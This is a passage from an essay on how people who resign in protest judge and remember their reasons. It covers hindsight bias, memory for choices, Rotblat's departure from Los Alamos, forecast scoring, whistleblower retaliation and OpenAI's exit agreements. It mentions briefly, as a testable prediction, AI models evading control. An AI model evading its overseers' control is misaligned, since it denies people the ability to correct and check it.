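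The most direct test is whether the leaver would have stayed if staying had clearly done more good. Suppose the firm had offered the engineer written authority to hold back all 1,000 brakes. If she cared mainly about the people in the lifts, she should have accepted. If she refused, she may have wanted clean hands more, or she may have had good reason to think the firm would break its promise. Such clear offers are rare. People who pass this test stay in their jobs, so leavers as a group will look keener on clean hands than objectors as a whole.

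The engineer can do a little better by testing her belief instead of her motive. Before deciding, she could ask whether she would still leave if the chance of a recall were only 5 per cent. If she would, her conscience is reason enough, and she has less need to persuade herself that the chance is 40 per cent. Dunning recommends having someone else make predictions about oneself. She could also ask a friend who knows the newspaper to estimate the chance of a recall before she tells the friend which answer she hopes for.

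### The responsible adult

Someone who stays can be just as attached to a flattering picture of himself as someone who resigns. Williams made this point about utilitarians, imagining a man who abandons somebody who depends on him, for the sake of the general welfare, but who doesn't seem to care much about any of the people he is supposed to be helping. Such a man may care instead about his image of himself as a virtuous utilitarian.

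Ben, who shared Ana's objection but kept his job at the ministry, could have a similar image of himself as the responsible adult. He may think that Ana made a gesture while he stayed to do the tedious work of limiting the damage. He may even count his friends' contempt as a sacrifice. Like the leaver in the original charge, he wants something for himself and then finds that the outcome requires it. His version depends on a guess about who would replace him and how much worse that person would be. Williams wrote his example so that George could be certain someone without his scruples would take the job, but Ben has no such guarantee and won't find out unless he leaves.

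The same tests work no better on Ben. He could be staying quietly because attention would ruin his influence, or because he has none. He puts up with unpleasantness, but he is also paid to stay. To test himself as the engineer did, Ben could write down what he expects to change by next spring and what result would persuade him to leave, then give the note to someone who will remember to ask him about it.

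## How leavers remember their reasons and judge whether they were right

Ana needs a note like Ben's too, because she will be explaining her resignation for years, mostly from memory. Suppose a scandal forces the ministry to drop the policy three years after she leaves, and she tells an interviewer that she resigned because she saw it coming. That may be true. But she could also reach that belief in two steps without lying at either. First, her memory of why she left changes, so that she remembers more of her objection and less of how tired she was and how evenly balanced her reasons were. Then she treats the scandal as proof of the reasons she now remembers. The result is a vindication story, a later account in which a leaver says that events have proved her right.

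### How people remember a choice

People's memories tend to favour whatever they chose. In *Misremembrance of Options Past* (2000), Mather, Shafir and Johnson had 142 Princeton students choose between two job candidates, each with four good features, such as being quite intelligent, and four bad ones, such as being easily discouraged. After five minutes on another questionnaire, the students went through a list of all 16 features and four new ones, and said which candidate each belonged to or whether it was new. They tended to credit the candidate they had chosen with more of the good features. The average bias was 0.22 standard deviations, where zero would mean that the choice had no bearing on memory. Choices between blind dates and between roommates produced biases of 0.22 to 0.44.

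These distortions were small, and the memories were mostly accurate. The students matched the good features they recognised to the right job candidate 82 per cent of the time, and the bad features 95 per cent of the time.

Resigning means rejecting something. Mather and colleagues also tested rejection, by asking 207 students to cross out the roommate they didn't want. The tilt was 0.28 overall, 0.30 for good features and 0.13 for bad ones. If leavers are like these students, Ana is more likely to forget the ministry's good points than to invent faults in it.

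A student who chose one candidate may have noticed more of that candidate's good points before choosing, which is the same selection problem as in the art-print experiments. Henkel and Mather, in *Memory attributions for choices*, avoided this problem by falsely telling some participants that they had chosen an option they had rejected. Those participants' memories then favoured the option they believed they had chosen. Ana could be wrong about why she resigned, though not about having resigned, and a belief that she left on principle might similarly bias the details she recalls. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in these experiments had a principle at stake.

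People also revise their memories of what they used to be like. In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984), the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross had students rate their own study skills, then randomly assigned them to a study-skills course or a waiting list. Students who took the course later remembered their original ratings as lower than they had been, while those on the waiting list did not. The course did not improve their grades, but they apparently kept believing it had worked by remembering their earlier skills as worse. *A comparison of conventional and retrospective measures of change in symptoms* reports something similar among patients who had hernia or gallbladder operations. Their improvement appeared larger when researchers relied on the patients' recall than when they compared ratings from before and after. Those patients had reason to think they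 had improved, but they overestimated how much.

By analogy, a leaver who sees her resignation as an awakening may remember herself as more naive before it than she was. She would then be surprised by old emails in which she argued with her manager.

### Hindsight

The second step depends on hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one expected it more strongly than one did. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. Students in Israel read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read only the passage. Others also read a final sentence giving the outcome. Fischhoff varied this sentence, so most of them read a false outcome. Both groups then estimated how probable each of four outcomes had been, given the facts in the passage.

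In one sample, students who had read no outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 per cent, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2 per cent. For a Gurkha victory, the figure was 21.3 per cent among students who had read no outcome and 38.4 per cent among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, the reported outcome seemed more likely to those who had read it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. He calculated that learning of an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. If Ana had thought a scandal 20 per cent likely, doubling the odds would mean she later thought it had been about 33 per cent likely.

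Some of this could be ordinary learning, since readers can learn something about two armies from the result of their war. Fischhoff asked another 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They still rated it 9.2 points higher than students who hadn't known. In a third experiment, students who knew the outcome guessed how others who didn't know it would answer, and overestimated by 8.7 points. Leavers may misjudge stayers in the same way. After the scandal, Ana may feel that Ben must have seen it coming and kept quiet, although the signs were no clearer to him than they had been to her.

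The closest parallel to her interview is a study by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked them to recall their predictions. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually gave to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed hadn't.

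FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. A 2021 attempt with 890 participants found a fairly large effect (d = 0.60), and FORRT records the other two, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. These mixed results are a reason not to assume hindsight bias in any particular leaver, though I would not call them a refutation of it. A shift of ten points also would not make someone who had seen no danger remember being certain of it.

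Hindsight bias and the study-skills result also predict different memories. Hindsight bias would lead Ana to remember that she knew all along, while the study-skills result would lead her to remember that she used to be blind. She could show both effects if she remembers being blind up to some turning point and clear-sighted after it. As with dissonance, a critic could find bias in whatever she says, unless he compares it with what she wrote at the time.

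### Reasons given at the exit and later

Researchers who study staff turnover have compared the reasons people give when they leave ordinary jobs with the reasons they give later. Lefkowitz and Katz (1969) found only a weak match between the reasons people gave in exit interviews and their answers to a later questionnaire. Zarandona and Camuso (1985) found that 38 per cent of leavers blamed pay and benefits at the exit and 4 per cent blamed their supervisor. Eighteen months later, 12 per cent blamed pay and benefits and 24 per cent blamed their supervisor.

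The leavers' later answers may have differed from their exit answers because their memories had drifted. Someone who left for more money may come to prefer a story about a bad boss, particularly if the new job pays less than she had hoped. Alternatively, the later answers may have been the honest ones. A person who needs a reference has good reason to tell the personnel department that she is leaving over pay, and much less reason to protect her old supervisor a year and a half later. Lefkowitz and Katz leaned towards this second explanation, since employees seemed to have held back their opinions when they left.

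Comparing exit interviews with later answers can't show whether leavers became more candid or their memories drifted, because both would produce the same change. A third account would help. If leavers had told a friend the real reason in the week they left, the friend's version should match the later answer if leavers became more candid, and the exit interview if their memories drifted. The employer's files are a poor substitute. Campion (1991), in *Meaning and Measurement of Turnover*, compared information from 325 people who had left a university with information from their supervisors and the personnel files, and found the organisation's records deficient.

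People who resign in protest have already made their awkward objection public, so they have less to admit about it later. They could still admit to a lesser motive. If the lift-brake engineer admits after ten years that the lost promotion mattered, her later account is probably more accurate than her first, since the admission does nothing for her reputation.

### Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos

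The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American atomic bomb project in December 1944 and published his reasons in 1985. He left quietly, so he wasn't resigning in protest at the time, though he later shared a Nobel Peace Prize for his campaign against nuclear weapons.

In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the 1985 article, Rotblat says he joined the project because he feared Hitler would get a bomb first. In March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Late that year, when it became evident that the Germans had abandoned their own bomb, Rotblat asked to leave. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then produced a dossier accusing him of planning to take secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat showed that much of it was fabricated, but he had to promise not to discuss his reason for going. He and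 James Chadwick, the head of the British team, agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland.

If this is accurate, the reason he gave when he left was a cover story and the one he gave forty years later was true, which would be a clear case of the candour reading. But the cover story was also believable, because his wife, Tola, was trapped in Poland. He learned in 1945 that she had not survived. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he recalled refusing British citizenship because he meant to go home, and taking all his belongings to Los Alamos so that he could travel straight to Poland. He therefore had personal reasons to return to Europe, in addition to the reason he later gave for leaving.

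Rotblat warned in his original article that he had left out personal elements which might still be important, as the historian of nuclear secrecy Wellerstein (2012) notes in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*. Wellerstein also passes on a stronger claim by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that Rotblat was pushed out. Several French scientists on the project wanted to return to Paris and see their old boss, a known Communist. This alarmed Groves and caused a row between the American and British governments. Chadwick could simplify his own position by removing everyone who wasn't British from the British team, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen.

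Martin Underwood went through Rotblat's papers as they became available. In *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013), he reported that some of them are inconsistent with parts of the published account and considered how the contradictions could have arisen.

The article simplifies at least one part of the story, taking Rotblat from the bomb to medical physics within a paragraph. *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) describes a slower change. Chadwick wanted Rotblat back in Liverpool partly to collate the nuclear data that British scientists were bringing home from the project, and Rotblat helped to build up nuclear physics there before moving to a London medical college in 1950. According to Wellerstein, he also taught people he knew were heading for the British atomic programme. This is all consistent with his having left Los Alamos on principle,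 but the break was less clean than the article suggests.

The dinner with Groves is harder to assess. Wellerstein finds Groves's remark plausible but a little "too perfect". In a comment on Wellerstein's post, Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, points out that the general did visit Los Alamos in March 1944, so the conversation could have taken place. But Rotblat stayed for eight more months. He said in 1998 that he had kept working in case the Germans found a shortcut, which suggests that the news about Germany influenced when he left more than the remark did. By 1985, after four decades of the Cold War, a comment about the Soviets would have stood out far more than it did in 1944. Similarly, Fischhoff found that students who had read different endings to the war in Nepal picked out different facts as important.

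It is unclear whether Rotblat asked to leave before Chadwick had a reason to want him gone, and how much his wife and his plans for Poland influenced him. The explanations are compatible, since he could have asked to leave in the same month that his superiors wanted him gone. Brown concludes that the circumstances were far more complicated than in the 1985 account but "no less noble". Rotblat's letters and notes from Los Alamos might have helped settle these questions, but the box he packed them in disappeared on the train to New York.

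Rotblat doesn't always present himself favorably in the article, either. He wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave any differently if a similar situation arose. Someone who remembered events only in ways that made him look good would probably have left that out.

### A failed prophecy and a failed study

A leaver's warning may also prove wrong. Many people believe that when a warning fails, those who believed it cling to it harder. The usual evidence is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They infiltrated a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago woman who predicted that a flood would destroy much of the world in December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. By their account, when the flood didn't come, believers who had avoided publicity began to seek converts. The book became a standard illustration of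 cognitive dissonance.

Thomas Kelly re-examined the case in 2025 using newly unsealed archives and found that the central claims of the published account were false. The group had been seeking converts well before the predicted date of the flood. Afterwards Martin recanted, the group broke up and the recruiting stopped. Kelly also found that the researchers had interfered heavily with the people they were observing, including by faking psychic messages, and that they knew their account was wrong.

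Dissonance theory has other evidence, some of it much better. But critics can no longer cite this case to argue that a leaver will become more committed to her view when her prediction fails. On Kelly's account, most of the believers reasonably gave up their belief when the flood didn't arrive. The false version lasted for nearly seventy years partly because it made a good story, and false accounts of vindication could last for the same reason.

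### What would count as being right

"These brakes are dangerous" is a poor prediction, because almost any later accident will seem to confirm it. The engineer could instead write, on the day she leaves, that there is a 60 per cent chance of at least one of the 1,000 brakes slipping by the end of March. Because this prediction specifies a date and a fault, she can't later count an accident ten years on, or a broken door, as confirmation.

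She also needs a rival forecast to compare with her own. If the firm would have said 60 per cent too, a slip in February is no evidence that she understood the brakes better than the firm did. If the firm said 5 per cent, the slip was 12 times as probable on her forecast as on the firm's, and she deserves a good deal of credit. If no brake slips, the result favours the firm's forecast, though less strongly, since she gave that outcome 40 per cent and the firm gave it 95.

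Someone then has to count the misses as well as the hits. A common method is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose the engineer made ten separate predictions at 60 per cent each and four came true. Each hit scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and each miss scores (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36, so her average is 0.28. She could truthfully tell an interviewer about four times she was right, but a person who knew nothing and said 50 per cent every time would have done better, with a score of 0.25.

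### Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts

Few leavers have published anything that could be scored like this, but Daniel Kokotajlo has. He resigned from OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI, and he refused exit terms that would have restricted his criticism. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Kokotajlo's best-known early forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, dates from August 2021, before he joined OpenAI. It described the coming years one by one, and much of it holds up well, including the spread of chatbots and the linking of many model calls into a more capable system. Other predictions were wrong. He expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but Meta had a system playing at a strong human level in 2022. He also expected propaganda and censorship to divide the internet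 into separate ideological territories, which has not happened on nearly the scale he described.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicted AI taking over AI research during 2027. Its authors later moved their estimates later, then earlier again. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reported that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest estimate had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. In the update, they also put the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

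Forecasters should update their forecasts when the evidence changes, but this makes scoring harder, because an admirer could quote whichever dated version turns out best. A fair score would include every version, weighted by how long each one stood. The November update can't vindicate the 2025 scenario, because 2027 hasn't happened yet and the update is another forecast by the same group. It rests mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

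In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of rival forecasts about AI. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records on general questions, missed by the most, along with the public. They had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 90 billion dollars in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached 100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Todd also scored his own prediction that models would reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September.

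That supports people who forecast rapid progress, as Kokotajlo did. But Todd found that the leaders of AI companies, who also expected rapid progress, had been only slightly too optimistic. Those leaders stayed, so Kokotajlo's success in forecasting the speed of progress can't show that he was right to leave.

They disagreed about how dangerous the technology was in their hands. Faster progress can add to the danger by leaving less time to make systems safe, but progress at any speed could go well or badly depending on whether safety methods keep up. To be vindicated about the danger, Kokotajlo would need dated predictions about events such as models evading control or a company dropping a safety commitment, and a rival who expected otherwise.

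Whether leaving helped is a separate question. AI would presumably have advanced at about the same pace if he had stayed. He could probably not have published *AI 2027* as an OpenAI employee, which counts in favour of leaving. But he also gave up whatever he might have changed inside the company, which can't be measured by scoring forecasts.

### Warnings that no outcome can refute

A leaver who predicted disaster can claim she was right even if it never comes, by saying that people heeded her warning. She would claim success whether or not the warning was sound, so her claim is no evidence that it was.

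The second half is sometimes true, which makes it tempting. If the firm reads the engineer's letter, recalls the lift brakes and finds the fault, she will deserve much of the credit for preventing accidents. The evidence for this is the fault the firm found and the recall it ordered after reading her letter. The absence of accidents adds very little, because there would also have been none if the brakes had been sound.

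Predictions about AI and human extinction are especially hard to score. Jacob Coxon reported that AI developers believe the technology "could" kill everyone before 2030. Humanity's survival to 2030 would be compatible with a risk of 10 per cent, or even 50, and if the prediction came true, nobody would be alive to score it. Such a forecast can be tested only on intermediate steps, which the forecaster has to name beforehand.

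The engineer can make her warning testable by adding one more case to the note she writes on the day she leaves. She can write that if the firm changes nothing, the winter is as cold as usual, and all 1,000 brakes hold, she will say publicly that she was probably wrong.

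## Who rewards and who punishes the leaver

By spring, the engineer may have a lot to lose by keeping that promise. Suppose a lift-safety charity hired her because of her warning, and most of her new friends are people who admired her for it. If all 1,000 brakes have held and she says she was probably wrong, she could lose the job and some of the friends. Her old colleagues, who took her letter as an insult, are unlikely to welcome her back.

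Even if nobody asks her to lie, she now has good reason to look hard for signs that the winter was mild or that the firm changed something, because her note excused her in either case. In Kunda's terms, wanting to keep a salary or a circle of friends can give a person a directional goal as easily as vanity can.

In *Becoming an Ex* (1988), the sociologist Helen Rose Ebaugh described how people build a new life after leaving an important role. A former nun, she drew on interviews with 185 people, including former doctors, police officers and convicts. They typically began with doubts, looked for alternatives, reached a turning point and then created an "ex-role". This last stage can go on for years because the old identity doesn't disappear with the job and the person has to manage it, as Wright explains in *Becoming an Ex-Founder*.

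A former nun can choose not to mention the convent to new acquaintances, but Ana has less choice because people invite her to speak as the analyst who left the ministry over its policy. If she dropped her objection, they would no longer have that reason to invite her. Ebaugh's stages suggest why dropping it would be hard, but they are based on what people remembered after leaving, and they don't show whether anyone's beliefs became less accurate.

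### Former members of religious movements

Sociologists have argued since the 1970s about how far an audience shapes a leaver's account. They study people who leave new religious movements, such as the Unification Church, and call someone who turns publicly against the group an apostate. Wilson, in *Apostates and New Religious Movements*, argued that an apostate has to justify two sudden reversals, joining the faith and then condemning it. A story in which the group caught him at a vulnerable moment can explain both. Wilson treated the "atrocity story" as a recognised genre, and thought it suited journalists who cared more about sensational copy than truth.

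David Bromley paid attention to who takes the leaver in. He distinguished defectors, who leave on terms that the group largely controls, from whistleblowers, who take evidence to an outside regulator, and apostates, who join the group's organised opponents. A leaver might describe her time in the group quite differently depending on whether she went to a regulator, which needs proof of a breach, or to a campaign, which needs a story that will win supporters.

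Some survey evidence fits this. Bitter Winter, a website sympathetic to new religious movements, reports on former members of New Acropolis, a philosophical movement. Among those who had been in contact with anti-cult organisations, 90 per cent considered it a cult and 80 per cent believed it had brainwashed them, compared with 10.3 and 6.7 per cent of the others. But people who already think they were in a cult are much more likely to contact an anti-cult organisation. The survey didn't record what people thought before the contact, so it can't separate that selection effect from the influence of new allies.

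The psychologist Michael Langone objected that sociologists were suspicious only of former members' accounts. According to Surf Wiki, he asked why nobody called current members' happy reports "benevolence tales". Current members also have an audience, and may live and work with it. Langone also complained that nobody had checked whether the atrocity tales were true until 1996, when sociologists had been using the label for well over a decade.

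Kent and Swanson (2017) tested Wilson's advice that researchers and courts should avoid apostates entirely. They examined two court cases in which former members opposed current ones, and judged most of the former members' information credible. Two cases are too few to estimate how often former members are credible, but even one case can show how important the evidence a court might ignore by following Wilson's advice can be. Deborah Layton fled the Peoples Temple settlement at Jonestown, Guyana, and in June 1978 swore an affidavit describing rehearsals for mass suicide, five months before more than 900 people died there.

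Former members can also know things that nobody else will reveal. Melton and Ashcraft (2021) note that groups sometimes withhold information about leaders' illegal or embarrassing acts, and that ex-members' writing has alerted researchers to issues they had ignored.

Both sides of this dispute had interests at stake. Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, pointed out that the idea of brainwashing lets former members blame the group for a choice they regret, and gives "deprogrammers", who tried to reverse conversions, a justification for their trade. On the other side, Kliever wrote *The Reliability of Apostate Testimony* as an expert opinion requested by the Church of Scientology. These interests don't settle whether a particular account is true. Wilson gave good reasons to expect former members' accounts to be shaped, but he would have had courts treat them as worthless, even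 though a shaped account can still have some value as evidence.

### What happened to people who exposed fraud

The data on penalties and rewards are better for corporate whistleblowers than for protest resigners. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and looked closely at 27 that employees had brought to light. More than a third of those employees hid their identity. Of the rest, 82 per cent said the company had fired them, pressed them to quit or significantly changed their duties. Several said they wouldn't do it again. The lawyer for James Bingham, who had exposed problems at Xerox, said Bingham would never get another job in corporate America.

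Those percentages describe about 17 named people, so 82 per cent is about 14 of them. Twenty-nine per cent sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues couldn't tell whether firms had dismissed them for complaining internally or whether they had gone public in revenge for being dismissed.

Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe reported in 1999 that more than two-thirds of the whistleblowers they studied had lost their jobs or been forced to retire. But according to *Whistleblowing is bound to increase*, Joshi's 2005 interview with Rothschild, she found respondents through a brief article in *Parade* magazine. People who had suffered were probably more likely to reply. In a 2011 national survey cited by the CFA Institute, only 22 per cent of American workers who had reported wrongdoing said they experienced retaliation. Most of these workers had presumably told a manager about something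 much smaller than a fraud that made the newspapers.

Someone who resigns in protest is closer to the people in the newspapers, except that her employer can no longer fire her. It can still give her a bad reference or threaten to sue, and other firms may not want to hire someone who might denounce them next.

The rewards are rarer but can be very large. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Three of the employees in the study received 35, 35 and 70 million dollars. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, where such awards are most available, compared with 14 per cent elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues found a smaller share of frivolous lawsuits in healthcare than in other industries, which suggests that the awards do not attract more false accusations.

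That may be because the award depends on the government recovering money, so an accuser usually gets nothing if the claim fails. A book advance or a salary from a campaign group comes with no such condition. Journalists' rewards also arrive early. Within a year of exposing a fraud, three of the 17 journalists in the study (18 per cent) had been promoted, compared with 10 per cent of similar colleagues, and none had moved down, compared with 12 per cent. The sample is small, but if the pattern holds, the reporter often gains from a story that ruins the source. The reporter therefore has a reason to want the dramatic version, and the source may depend on the reporter. Alford found that whistleblowers wanted publicity partly because they thought it protected them.

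### Why old colleagues may turn away

*The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) showed that people's opinion of someone who refuses to do something on principle can depend on whether they have done it themselves. In one experiment, participants looked at a line-up of burglary suspects in which the evidence pointed to the only Black man. They then evaluated a supposed earlier participant who had either accused him or called the task offensive and refused to choose. Observers who had not done the task preferred the refuser, but participants who had already accused the Black suspect disliked the refuser.

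Participants seem to have disliked him because they expected him to disapprove of them. *Do-gooder derogation* (2011) reports that this expectation statistically accounted for the rejection, and that the rejection weakened when participants first had a chance to affirm their own worth. The paper places the result among other findings of hostility towards people who seem morally superior.

If this carries over to workplaces, Ana's colleagues who wrote the ministry's briefings will like her less after she leaves, while strangers who read about her will like her more. She will lose touch with the people best able to correct her, and her new admirers will know far too little about the ministry to do so. Her colleagues' dislike is no evidence that she was wrong, because the participants in the line-up experiment would have disliked the refuser no matter how right he was.

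Rejection isn't inevitable, though, and an experiment with a stranger's answer sheet doesn't test how people treat someone they have been friends with for years. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) describe conflicting research on moral objectors, some of which suggests that objecting can win approval by reaffirming values a group shares. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon while staying at Anthropic. In a study described by INFORMS, only 11 per cent of people who suffered retaliation said that co-workers had stopped socialising with them.

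### OpenAI's exit agreements

An employer can also use money to keep a leaver quiet. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit documents contained a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. In the passage quoted by Willison (2024), she wrote that the ban lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement would break it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

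Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. According to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature. Hasnain quotes one letter, which gave leavers 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, whose signature was on the letter, acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019.

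Daniel Kokotajlo had already refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly 2 million dollars, and *OpenAI exodus* puts it at 85 per cent of his family's net worth. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage. William Saunders, who had resigned two months before Kokotajlo, answered "no comment" when asked why. At the time, an outsider could not tell whether Saunders had no complaint or had one he couldn't voice. That June, he and Kokotajlo were among 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public.

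A contract that forbids leavers from criticising their former company but allows praise can distort what the public hears, even if nobody changes their mind or exaggerates. Suppose 100 people leave a company, and 60 think well of it while 40 think badly of it. If 36 of the critics sign, and everyone who is free to speak does so, the public hears 60 favourable accounts and 4 critical ones. About 6 per cent of the accounts are critical, although 40 per cent of the leavers are critics.

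The four who refused are also unlikely to be typical critics. Some may be rich enough not to mind the loss, but people are generally more willing to risk a fortune over a danger they consider grave than over one they consider moderate. The public therefore hears from too few critics, and those few sound unusually alarmed. A reader who attributes their alarm to bitterness or new friends could be wrong, because the contract alone would tend to silence the less alarmed critics.

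How much this contract mattered is less clear. In the discussion under *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI*, one former employee who had signed said that the money had never affected any decision. He or she was influenced more by confidentiality agreements, the company's informal power over former colleagues, and a wish to remain a neutral expert. Another former employee received an email lifting the ban on criticism, but he was apparently still forbidden to mention that the ban had existed, so he had to ask permission to say that he was now free to criticize the company.

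Piper wrote in the same discussion that she was confident OpenAI had released nearly everyone, apart from people whose agreements bound both sides. Most of those released still said nothing in public, so some of the silence must have had causes other than the ban. The post's main concern was at least 12 former employees working on AI policy and 6 on safety evaluations, since outsiders rely on such people to judge the companies impartially.

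### Whistleblower law in late 2026

American law still protects these people unevenly. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection, explain that the federal rule covering dangers to the public applies only to government employees. Most state laws, though not New York's, protect only reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks AI researchers worry about aren't illegal. Retaliation is also hard to prove. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the reason was an allegation of sexual discrimination, which she denies.

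California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects some employees who warn of a danger even when no law has been broken. But the danger has to be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed the group of employees the law covers.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. He and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Legislators were still fighting over other parts of that bill in mid-November (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford,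 2026) counted three serious bills to regulate the most advanced AI, all still proposals.

The wording of such laws could influence what insiders say. An employee in California who fears a moderate harm has a legal reason to describe it as a catastrophe. Under Grassley's wording, she would instead have a reason to give specifics, such as the name of the model and the test it failed.

### Which way the pressures push

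Penalties mostly affect whether a leaver speaks at all, while rewards mostly come afterwards, to people who have already accepted the penalty. The two therefore don't balance. The threat of losing equity keeps milder critics quiet, and the approval of new allies then encourages the remaining ones to make stronger claims. As a result, outsiders are likely to hear too little criticism, and what they do hear will tend to be too severe.

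Confidentiality and publicity can also combine to produce warnings that are alarming but vague. A leaver who is not allowed to reveal internal test results can still say that her former employer is reckless, and journalists would rather print that than nothing. Platformer ran an article titled *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, but a leaver under a confidentiality agreement may be unable to answer that question.

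A new employer can bias a leaver's claims in a different direction. Jan Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety and then joined Anthropic, a rival co-founded by Dario Amodei, another critic who had left OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). Todor Markov was working at Anthropic when he called Altman "a person of low integrity" in a declaration supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, April 2025). All three may have chosen Anthropic because they already held these views. But working at a rival makes it more awkward to criticise what both companies do than what only the old company does. Coxon, who gave up his equity and attacked both companies, had no such reason to spare either.

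Opposing pressures can cancel out when they affect the same person and the same claim. If the engineer has a book contract but hopes to work for another lift manufacturer, she gains from sounding dramatic and loses from sounding reckless. These pressures may not cancel exactly, and an outsider can't measure the difference. It is easier to make the reward depend on accuracy, as the False Claims Act roughly does. The charity that hired the engineer could promise in writing to keep her on even if the brakes turn out to be safe.

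## The pressures before the decision

The charity's salary, the new admirers and the angry colleagues all come after the engineer resigns. While she is deciding, she has an ordinary week's work to do, and she will keep her job unless she acts to leave it.

People tend to prefer leaving things as they are more strongly than their reasons justify, which is called status quo bias. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) asked people to imagine inheriting money and choosing among four investments. Some read that they had inherited cash, while others read that much of the money was already in one of the four investments and would cost almost nothing to move. More people chose an investment when the money was already in it. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the original scenarios with 627 Americans and found strong support for the bias in three, including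 the investments and a choice between college jobs, but not in a choice of car colour.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found a substantial status quo bias in the health and retirement plans that university staff actually chose. Real choices are harder to interpret, though, since someone who keeps an old health plan may simply like her doctor. Ben may have an equally good reason to keep his job at the ministry, because he knows what it is like and can only guess about the next employer. He could ask himself whether he would apply for the job today, knowing what he knows now. If he wouldn't, and the trouble of moving isn't enough to keep him there, he is probably staying because of status quo bias.

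### Persisting with a choice that is going badly

Ben also chose this job, which may make him slower to admit that it was a mistake. Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for persisting with a course of action even as the results get worse. Barry Staw ran the classic experiment in 1976 with 240 students at the University of Illinois (described in Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*). Some students gave 10 million dollars to one of a company's two divisions, while others read that another manager had already made that choice. All of them then saw five years of results and divided another 20 million dollars between the divisions. Students gave the most money to the division chosen earlier when they had picked it themselves and it had done badly. Staw thought they were trying to justify their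 first decision.

When Dhanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with 400 people, they confirmed only part of this.

| Average given to the division chosen earlier (millions of dollars) | Participant chose it | Someone else chose it |
|---|---|---|
| It had done well | 11.49 | 9.02 |
| It had done badly | 8.41 | 6.99 |

In one replication of Staw's study, people favoured a division more if they had chosen it, but they gave it less money when it failed, whereas Staw's students had given more. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists two other replications, one with mixed results and one that failed.

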